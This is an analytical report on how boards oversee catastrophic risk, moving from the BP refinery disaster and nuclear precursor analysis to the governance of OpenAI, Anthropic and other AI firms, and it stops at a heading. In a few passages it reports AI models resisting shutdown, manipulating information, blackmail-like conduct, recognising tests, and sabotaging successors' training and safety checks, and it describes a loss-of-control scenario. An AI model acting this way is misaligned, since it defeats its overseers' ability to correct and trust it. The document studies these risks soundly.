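On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any, while faulty instruments and alarms failed to show how full it was. The tower overflowed, pressure valves opened, and the liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people, injured 180 and damaged houses three-quarters of a mile away. The authorities told 43,000 people to stay indoors. This account comes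 from *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

Eight months earlier, managers at the refinery had told the head of BP's refining business that the site's rate of recordable injuries was the "best ever". But incidents in which a substance escaped from the equipment meant to hold it rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. On 15 March 2005 the site's safety plan included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever.

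Safety engineers distinguish between personal safety and process safety. The first concerns injuries to individual workers, such as those from falls, and the second concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases. Harnesses, seat belts and careful habits protect workers from injury, while preventing explosions depends on working valves and alarms and on replacing corroded pipes. A site can therefore improve one kind of safety while the other gets worse.

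Managers at Texas City also had a reason to favour personal safety over process safety. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion reported that managers were judged on injuries during their own time in the job, whereas the consequences of neglected equipment might not appear until after they had left. The refinery's bonus formula included the share of process-safety repairs and other follow-up tasks that staff finished on time until BP dropped that measure in 2003. The share fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. Managers' bonus scores rose in 2004, although three people died at the refinery that year.

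BP's regulator, OSHA, had a similar blind spot. It focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that this left less attention for rare, catastrophic accidents.

BP then appointed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, to review its five American refineries. According to Izundu, an oil industry journalist, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel (2007) also warned that time without a process accident does not necessarily mean all is well, and can make people complacent. By the rule of three, if a refinery has gone twenty years without an explosion, the upper limit on its yearly risk is still about 14 per cent.

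### What BP's directors knew

The accident investigators blamed the board as well as the managers. BP had left safety largely to its business units, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that neither senior executives nor directors effectively oversaw major accident risk. Reports to the board did not mention the refinery's three major accidents. But Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the agency, said that BP had shared critical audits with executives in London and with at least one member of its executive board, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. In a speech that Claims Journal (2007) reported, she said the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" the audits.

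If the directors never received the audits, they needed a better reporting system. The Delaware courts faulted Blue Bell's board for lacking such a system. If the directors received the audits and did nothing, they may not have understood what a falling repair rate meant at a refinery. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to add a director with expertise in process safety. No test of independence requires such expertise, and Bowen and Taillard's work suggests that a push for independence can remove people who have it.

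The agency's investigators were careful, but they judged the board by working backwards from one explosion. They did not look at the boards of companies whose refineries had no explosion, and some of those boards may have been just as inattentive.

### Deepwater Horizon

Five years after Texas City, BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico with the Deepwater Horizon rig, which had gone seven years without a lost-time injury. If about 100 people were working on the rig at any time, that record covers 700 worker-years, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4 such injuries a year per 100 workers. This is good evidence that everyday work on the rig was safe. But for blowouts, the record covers only seven rig-years, which is too few to exclude a yearly risk of 35 per cent.

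The explosion injured 16 people besides the 11 it killed, according to Martin (2026) in *What Directors Get Wrong About Workplace Safety*. She points to a similar gap in figures for the United States. Between 2013 and 2023, recordable injuries fell from 3.3 to 2.4 per 100 workers, while the rate of preventable deaths at work stayed at about 3 per 100,000. Some of the gap may come from changes in what employers record. Martin also has a stake in the argument, since she runs the National Safety Council, which campaigns for companies to replace injury rates with other indicators. But deaths are hard to leave out of the figures, and their flat rate makes it doubtful that workplaces became a quarter safer.

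Texas City and Deepwater Horizon are famous because they exploded, so we cannot use them alone to estimate how often a low injury rate precedes a disaster. That would also require the injury rates of similar sites that did not explode. There is also an argument that preventing injuries and preventing disasters should go together. The consultants at Texas City thought that when managers tolerated dangerous equipment, workers learned to tolerate risks in their own behaviour. If so, careless companies would tend to do badly at both.

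Injury records are a weak basis for judging the risk of a disaster that has not happened. The Texas City refinery tracked both injuries and leaks, and leaks rose by half while managers were celebrating the injury figures.

### Smaller failures of the same kind

The leaks at the Texas City refinery were more informative about the risk of an explosion than the injuries were, because an explosion starts with a leak. A precursor event is a smaller failure of the same kind that could have led to a disaster. The refinery had eight earlier incidents involving the system that released the liquid in 2005. In the five years before the explosion, more than three-quarters of the start-ups of the same tower had filled it beyond the range of its level gauge, and in nearly half the level stayed there for over an hour.

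In August 2004, before the fatal explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, its process safety manager told colleagues that the refinery accounted for more than 90 per cent of the money that BP's refineries had lost to process accidents that year. A director who had seen that figure would have known which refinery to examine, whereas the injury rate gave less reason for concern. This precursor seems clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, since a refinery can have expensive accidents for years without a fatal explosion.

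Precursors are also easier to study statistically because they happen more often. In the calculation for disasters, researchers needed about 47 events in the unreformed group to detect a halving, however rare the event. Suppose the tank at the varnish factory bursts once in 1,000 years on average, but such factories have ten small leaks a year. Researchers would need about 47,000 factory-years in each group to detect a halving of bursts, but only about five to detect a halving of leaks.

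Halving the number of leaks halves the risk of disaster only if the chance that a leak ends in disaster stays the same. If a company has ten leaks a year and one leak in 10,000 ends in disaster, the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000. If directors halve the number of leaks while budget cuts weaken the alarms, so that one leak in 5,000 now ends in disaster, the yearly risk is still 1 in 1,000. Researchers who count precursors such as leaks therefore also need some way to judge how close each one came to disaster.

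### How the nuclear regulator turns events into probabilities

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants, has analysed accident precursors for decades. In 1978 a committee reviewing an early study of reactor risk recommended applying the study's methods to precursors. After part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the NRC set up its accident sequence precursor programme that summer, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

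The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the programme works. Federal rules require the companies that run reactors to report certain events and equipment failures. Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory review 100 to 200 of these reports a year and discard about 85 per cent, using set criteria such as whether a safety system failed. NRC analysts examine the rest. For a serious case, they change a computer model of that plant to match what happened, for example by entering a failed component as failed. The model contains the ways an accident could unfold and the chance of each step, and the analysts use it to calculate the probability of damage to the reactor core.

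The calculation depends on whether anything set off an emergency. Some invented figures show the difference. A plant has a 3 per cent chance each year of losing electricity from the grid. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails 2 per cent of the time, and a steam-driven pump that can cool the core without them but fails 5 per cent of the time. If all of these fail, the core is damaged. Treating the failures as independent, the normal yearly risk is

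$$0.03\times0.02\times0.02\times0.05=6\times10^{-7}$$

Now suppose that one generator has been broken for three months without anyone noticing, and the grid held up throughout. Over those three months the risk was

$$0.25\times0.03\times1\times0.02\times0.05=7.5\times10^{-6}$$

and after subtracting the normal risk for a quarter of a year, the increase is about 7 in a million. The NRC counts a faulty condition as a precursor if it raises the chance of core damage by at least 1 in a million, so this is one, though nothing happened.

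If the grid had failed during those three months, the analysts would calculate the probability of core damage given that failure. That probability is $0.02\times0.05$, or 1 in 1,000, even if the remaining generator started at once and nobody outside the plant noticed. The NRC calls an event at that level a significant precursor and reports it to Congress. Whether the estimate is 7 in a million or 1 in 1,000 therefore depends on whether a storm happened to bring down a power line.

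The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 reports from 2024, of which 24 needed further analysis and nine proved to be precursors. An inspection found a tenth precursor that no company had reported. Six of the ten involved a faulty emergency generator.

### Do the probabilities mean anything?

It is hard to check an estimated probability of core damage for an event that did not damage the core. One rough test is whether the probabilities add up to about the number of accidents. The probabilities for the significant precursors that the NRC lists from 1973 to 1979 add up to about 0.96, excluding Three Mile Island, which was the only accident in those years. This is weak evidence that the probabilities are right, because a single accident is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, and nearly three-quarters of the total comes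 from two events. One of them, a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, was assigned a probability of 0.4.

The analysts also knew about Three Mile Island when they did these calculations. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open in the same way at Three Mile Island, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators misread the situation. The NRC has since given the Davis-Besse event a score of 1 in 1,000, but it had no programme to score such events in 1977, and the people who needed the lesson did not learn of it.

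According to the NRC, there has been no significant precursor since 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse found cracks in the reactor vessel's lid and damage to the lid itself. Together with other faults, the cracks and damage raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000. The plant had been running in this condition for some time, but the risk could not be analysed until workers found the problem. Similarly, a corroding tank that no one inspects would add no precursors to the record.

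The NRC's count of precursors fell from 138 in an earlier ten-year period to 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any decade since the programme began. Two events, in both of which a plant lost power from the grid, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk from those 74 precursors, so the trend in risk depends on when a couple of events occurred. The NRC's conclusion in its 2024 report, that the absence of rising trends is a sign that companies are managing risk effectively, is therefore too strong. The report also notes 16 precursors involving emergency generators in the latest three years, which equals the highest number in the programme's history.

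### What the method needs

The NRC can estimate the risk from a broken generator because engineers know what a generator does. Every American reactor has a model of what must fail, and in what order, before the core is damaged. Each step has its own record of successes and failures, which is much longer than the record of accidents. Engineers multiply the probabilities of failure at each step to estimate the probability of core damage. The estimate excludes any route to disaster that they leave out of the model. Most of the models still do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, even though a fire produced the worst score since 1973, so analysts have to judge those separately.

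Multiplying the probabilities also gives the right answer only when the failures are independent. In the invented plant, it gives a 1 in 2,500 chance that both generators fail. If both contain a part from the same bad batch, the true chance could be close to 1 in 50, and every number that depends on it would be too low by a factor of about 50. The NRC checks whether faults overlapped in time, but its analysts look back no more than a year. A company also does not usually have to report the failure of one component if others could do the same job.

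The programme also depends on compulsory reporting. Texas City had its own reporting systems, but three of the eight earlier incidents in the system that failed were in none of BP's databases, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. According to the site's 2005 safety plan, people there were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. A board that rewarded managers for having few precursors would make this worse. Compulsory reporting does not remove the problem, as the tenth precursor of 2024 shows, but inspectors who visit the plants can catch some of what the companies miss.

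The method does not cover deliberate harm, and the NRC excludes reports about security from the programme. Engineers can use data from other generators to estimate how often one will fail, but they cannot estimate the risk of sabotage this way, because a saboteur can choose to act when the backup is out of service.

### Testing boards with precursors

Researchers could match precursors to the boards of the companies that own the plants, and ask whether plants with more independent or more expert directors have fewer precursors. The National Academy of Engineering describes the programme as measuring risk across all operating plants, not at individual ones, and the data become thin when divided up. A study comparing two equal groups of plants needs about 70 precursors in total to detect a halving in their rate, and the whole industry produced 74 in ten years. Not all of those were separate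 events, because one faulty generator can count once for each of two reactors at the same site.

If half the industry had reformed its boards in 2015, a decade of data would have been just enough to detect a halving of precursors, assuming that the companies that reformed were otherwise like the rest. The result would mostly reflect minor precursors, since two events accounted for most of the risk. Detecting a 9 per cent reduction would take nearly 500 years of data at 2015–2024 rates.

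## What are the overseers of AI companies charged with?

The NRC scores every event against one harm, damage to a reactor core. Judging the overseers of AI companies in a similar way requires knowing which harms they should prevent and what they can do about them. The answers vary by company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a non-profit foundation above its board, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a trust that elects some of its directors. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have ordinary boards. All six have promised to have a safety committee, a group of directors or trustees responsible for overseeing the risks of the company's AI models.

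### The White House Accord

The promise is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of the six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump told federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control:

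1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, meaning how far they behave as their developers intend, both in training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the people who run them and from the internal and external checkers, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

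Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way. Staff keep the books, internal auditors test the procedures, an outside firm audits the results, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. But financial auditors work to common standards, whereas the Accord, as Business Standard points out, provides no common auditor or single method of testing. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

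The Accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as risks to monitor. Under the Accord, companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into computer systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. As reported, the list has no threshold of severity. California's SB 53, by contrast, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident.

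The committee's task under the Accord is to see that the company fixes known problems. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Business Standard mentions a power to delay or stop a release, or a duty to tell the public what the auditors found.

Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accept that governments may later write its measures into law. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work.

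### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh other people's interests alongside those of shareholders. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls this company and owns 26 per cent of it, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

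OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, although an owner of 26 per cent could not normally choose the whole board. It has this power under a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy California's before it could reorganise without a legal fight. The non-profit's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 is a precedent for the foundation's power, although he returned four days later.

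The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. Under the memorandum, it can require OpenAI to change its safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can stop an approved release, but if it does nothing, the approval stands.

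Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. They oversee the company on behalf of a charity while helping to run it for its shareholders as well as the public. OpenAI has kept some members of the safety committee partly outside this arrangement. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, can attend meetings of the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

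The foundation is also a shareholder, so it gains when a release is profitable and can lose no more than its stake. In this way it is like the large investor whom the NYSE would still count as independent.

The Preparedness Framework is the best guide to the harms that OpenAI's overseers have in mind. Its 2025 version concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) describes a broader danger, the irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. He thinks that once AI can fully automate AI research, progress might accelerate so much within six months that developers would lose control of what they had built, and that most people could then die. He estimates the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He describes these figures, which cover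 AI development in general and not only OpenAI, as subjective beliefs. Even so, 4 per cent a year is 40 times the chance of disaster in the invented example of the $100 billion company.

Outsiders can see little of the committee's work. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and charity law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law requires so little disclosure.

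### What a public benefit corporation must balance

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the company's founding document. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

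In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth. Gadinis thinks the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. In a public benefit corporation, they might also have had to consider whether he was the right person.

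The same difference applies to safety decisions. Directors of a public benefit corporation may buy the $1 billion precaution from the worked example and say openly that they did so to protect outsiders. They may also reject it, because the law requires them to balance the three interests but doesn't set how much weight each one gets.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under Delaware's statute, the people suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives Anthropic an expected value of $1.5 trillion, so $2 million would be little more than a millionth of the company. Large investors can easily meet this requirement. Someone who has been harmed by the company but owns no shares cannot sue on this ground, just as the families of Blue Bell's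 victims could not enforce its directors' duty of oversight.

Under the statute, a court will also accept the directors' decision if they are well informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. At least every two years, the company must send shareholders a statement of how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects, but the statute does not require it to show the statement to anyone else.

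Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit corporation form allows directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic set up the trust to fill that gap.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust should have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Anthropic's founders helped choose the original group.

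The trust holds one special Class T share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. Under the 2023 design, they would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. According to Anthropic, directors elected by the trustees became a majority of the board in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined.

By the time Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the board had seven seats, and Stokel-Walker reports that the trust could appoint and remove the holders of four. One of the four may depend on the founders' consent. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, three directors answer to the trust alone and three to the other shareholders. The trust nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that director only with the agreement of the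 board's nominating committee. HeadTopics used AI to help rewrite a news agency's story, so it is a weak source for this detail. But the blogger thezvi, who read the filing itself, also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If HeadTopics is right, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats by itself.

The seven founders hold another special share, Class F, through Founder LLC. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Ordinary shares, held by both the founders and public investors, carry the other 49.9 per cent. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the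 majority decides. Any four of the seven can therefore settle an ordinary shareholder vote.

Unlike the trustees, the founders own large stakes in the company. Each held between 241 and 246 million ordinary shares at the end of September 2026, though they have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board.

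Nasdaq, like the NYSE, exempts a company from some of its independence rules if one holder controls the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects a majority of the directors, according to KSL. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, which would otherwise have to consist of independent directors.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to persuade the directors to do it or replace some of them with people who would. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will lapse and the directors will serve three-year terms in three groups. Thezvi expects the trust to have the greater say from then on.

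### Which harms Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The company's October filing lists the committee's members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The company's published policy gives the fullest description of the dangers it wants its directors and trustees to consider.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" means the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The version in force from July 2026 describes four levels of capability that call for stronger precautions:

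- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
- People rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
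- AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

The third involves AI systems themselves and does not require a malicious user. For example, a developer might use a model to help train its successor and check whether that successor is safe, which would give the model a chance to tamper with both the training and the safety check.

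Anthropic says it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". By that standard, managers have to count harm that shareholders would never pay for.

The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic has issued nine versions of it since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and the company does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

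Under the policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It may remove sensitive details. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must approve a report if the decision to go ahead depends partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger the company adds to what already exists. GovAI does not mention a separate vote on the release. In April 2026 the company also gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026).

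### What the prospectus reveals and leaves out

A company that offers shares to the public must publish a prospectus, which describes its business and the risks of investing in it. In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic also warned that its models might resist being shut down, hide or manipulate information, or behave in ways resembling blackmail. It acknowledged that its ability to judge whether its models are safe is significantly limited because some of them can recognise when they are being tested.

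About 80 of the draft's 261 pages covered risks, nearly twice as many as described the business. The law requires this material for investors' benefit, so the draft presents even human extinction as a risk of buying the shares. Anthropic also warns that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to shareholders.

The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety. The company has said elsewhere that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July 2026.

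The prospectus is also unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. Directors can overrule a chief executive without such a requirement, but it would ensure that they heard about a model before its release.

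### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

The other four signatories have no equivalent of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust. Their shareholders elect the directors, though at three of the companies one or two people have most of the influence over the vote.

Google belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with extra votes and together control about half of all votes. Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto was not legally binding, as La Nación notes. Google also receives shares in Anthropic, a competitor, of a class that generally has no votes, so it can gain from Anthropic's success without electing any of Anthropic's directors.

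In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The harm fell mainly on people who owned no shares. According to The Straits Times, shareholder activists had tried for years to raise these concerns at annual meetings, and Meta had resisted them. The activists could not outvote Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes.

xAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which listed its shares in June 2026 in an offering that concentrated power with Musk. Investors who want to influence xAI therefore have to do so through SpaceX's board, which also oversees rockets and satellites. SpaceX's prospectus had about 38 pages on risks out of 277, less than half as many as Anthropic's draft.

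Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which other companies train and run their models. It has one class of voting shares, and no single shareholder controls it. A safety committee at Nvidia could oversee the company's own models, but it would have no authority over the far more numerous models that other developers run on its chips.

Directors at all four companies can stop a release, since a board can overrule its managers. The reports on the Accord in Business Standard and Infosecurity Magazine do not name the committee that any of the four would use. As reported, companies need only "designate" a committee, which seems to let them assign the work to an existing audit committee.

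### The arrangements side by side

The table includes California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the largest models and so may not cover Nvidia.

| Body | Who appoints it | Financial stake | Harms in its mandate | Power to stop a release | What it or the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee under the White House Accord | Each company | Not specified | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking by models | None mentioned in reports of the Accord | Nothing mentioned in reports of the Accord |
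| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation owns 26% of the commercial company | Safety and security in general; OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI | Yes, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds | OpenAI must publish how it handles catastrophic risk, under SB 53 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | None | Threats to the long-term benefit of humanity | No direct power; it elects directors and must approve some Risk Reports | Nothing of its own |
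| Anthropic's board, including its safety and risk committee | The trust elects three or four of seven directors; the founders control the election of the rest | The founders on the board own large shareholdings | Harm to anyone the company materially affects; its policy covers weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research | Yes, but the prospectus does not make clear who decides | Company accounts; risks to investors; its approach to catastrophic risk, under SB 53; Risk Reports, under its own voluntary policy |
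| Boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (for xAI) | Shareholders, with founders holding much or most of the voting power | The founders' wealth is largely in the shares | Those in the Accord | Yes, through the board's general authority | Company accounts; risks to investors; their approach to catastrophic risk, under SB 53 |
| Nvidia's board | Shareholders, none of whom has control | Directors usually own some shares | Those in the Accord | Yes, but only for Nvidia's own models | Company accounts; risks to investors |

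## Which findings about independent directors carry over to AI companies?

Most of the better American evidence comes from the 2003 listing rules, which exempted companies where one owner or group held most of the votes. Of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, Nvidia is the only one that no person or group controls or comes close to controlling, so it is the only one much like the companies in the studies.

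### What has to match

A finding about independent directors should carry over to an AI company if independence means the same thing there as in the study, the companies are alike in the ways that matter, and directors can have their effect in the same way. For catastrophic risk, the outcome studied also needs some connection with catastrophe.

Board researchers use "independent" to mean independent of managers. Anthropic's trustees are also independent of its owners, and no shareholder can vote out the directors of OpenAI's foundation. Studies of the 2003 rules cannot show whether independence from owners helps. McKendall and her colleagues linked officers' and directors' shareholdings to serious environmental violations, which hints that it might, but they studied only 150 companies, in the 1980s.

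Adding independent directors may change little at Meta or SpaceX, where a founder holds most of the votes, if these founders are like the controlling families in Dyck and colleagues' study.

Whether independent directors can have their effect in the same way at AI companies depends on the information they have. Without common standards for testing models, a safety committee would have less to base its judgments on than an equally diligent and powerful audit committee.

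| Finding | Where it comes from | How AI companies differ | What the outcome says about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices became less volatile (Jiraporn and Lee) | American listed companies affected by the 2003 rules | Most have a controlling founder, trust or foundation | Almost nothing, because a small chance of ruin barely changes volatility |
| Injuries fell by 9 per cent (Guo and Wang) | 88 companies affected by the same rules | The people at risk are mostly not employees | Little, because injuries can fall while the danger of disaster grows |
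| Less misconduct with independent audit committees (Neville and colleagues) | 135 studies from more than 20 countries | No common standards for audits of AI controls | Something, if the committee receives reliable records |
| Profits fell where newcomers replaced insiders (Bowen and Taillard) | American listed companies affected by the 2003 rules | The technology is newer and changes faster | Possibly a lot, if the lost knowledge included knowledge of hazards |
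| Sites became cleaner when their directors' other companies did (Chen, De Silva and Slechten) | 2,877 American companies | Few other companies build such models, so directors have few places to learn | Something, because some toxic releases are smaller versions of a disaster |

Even if each of the four conditions has a 70 per cent chance of holding, there is only a 24 per cent chance that all four hold, assuming the chances are unrelated. A finding might still partly apply when one condition fails, but nobody has measured how much.

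### OpenAI, November 2023

One AI company's board has publicly used its greatest power, so we can see some of these mechanisms at work. In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the business below it and chose their own successors. Only a minority of them were allowed a financial interest in the business. Investors had accepted a cap on their profits and been advised to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the business and had committed up to $13 billion, but none of the six directors represented it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes this arrangement and what became of it.

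On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board and was not on the call, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had learned of the decision moments before, and other investors privately pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with their mission.

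On 19 November Microsoft said that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen as interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had removed Altman. On 22 November the board agreed to bring Altman back, and of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed.

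Why the directors acted is disputed. Fried and Reiter think worries about safety were at least part of the reason, but they concede that the directors may simply have disliked Altman. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust prompted the decision, rather than concerns about AI safety.

More evidence emerged in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit form. Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). When pressed about accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly said he was unaware of them or asked to see the specific testimony. The judge said the trial came down to whom the jurors believed (Mint, *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*). The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios,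 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case did not depend on why the board had dismissed Altman. Some witnesses also had interests of their own, because Musk owns a competitor and Murati has since co-founded one.

A loss of trust and a worry about safety may be less distinct than the dispute suggests. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. If she is right, the chief executive's lack of candour was also a safety problem.

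### Dismissing a chief executive

The Hermalin and Weisbach model of dismissal assumes that the replacement will inherit a working company. OpenAI's board chose Emmett Shear to succeed Murati, but if everyone who signed the letter had left, he would have been running a company of about 70 people.

A board that wants to protect outsiders also has to ask where the staff would go, because they could take the danger with them. Suppose a company has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, and a new chief executive would halve it. If the staff leave, they will rebuild the same models at a competitor with weaker oversight, where the chance is 1 in 500, and the old company will no longer matter. Let $q$ be the chance that they leave. Counting risk in thousandths, the dismissal makes the public safer only if

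$$0.5(1-q)+2q<1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q<\tfrac{1}{3}$$

Not everyone who signed the letter would necessarily have left, but 91 per cent of the staff had signed it. By this reasoning, directors who cared only about safety could have been right both to dismiss Altman on 17 November and to take him back on 22 November.

The usual research also assumes that managers want something the owners do not. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder, so there is little such conflict for the board to correct. Findings about restraining a chief executive for the owners' benefit probably apply best to Nvidia. But directors at any of the six companies can insist that the chief executive tell them the truth, which is what OpenAI's board said it wanted.

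### Whom the directors answer to

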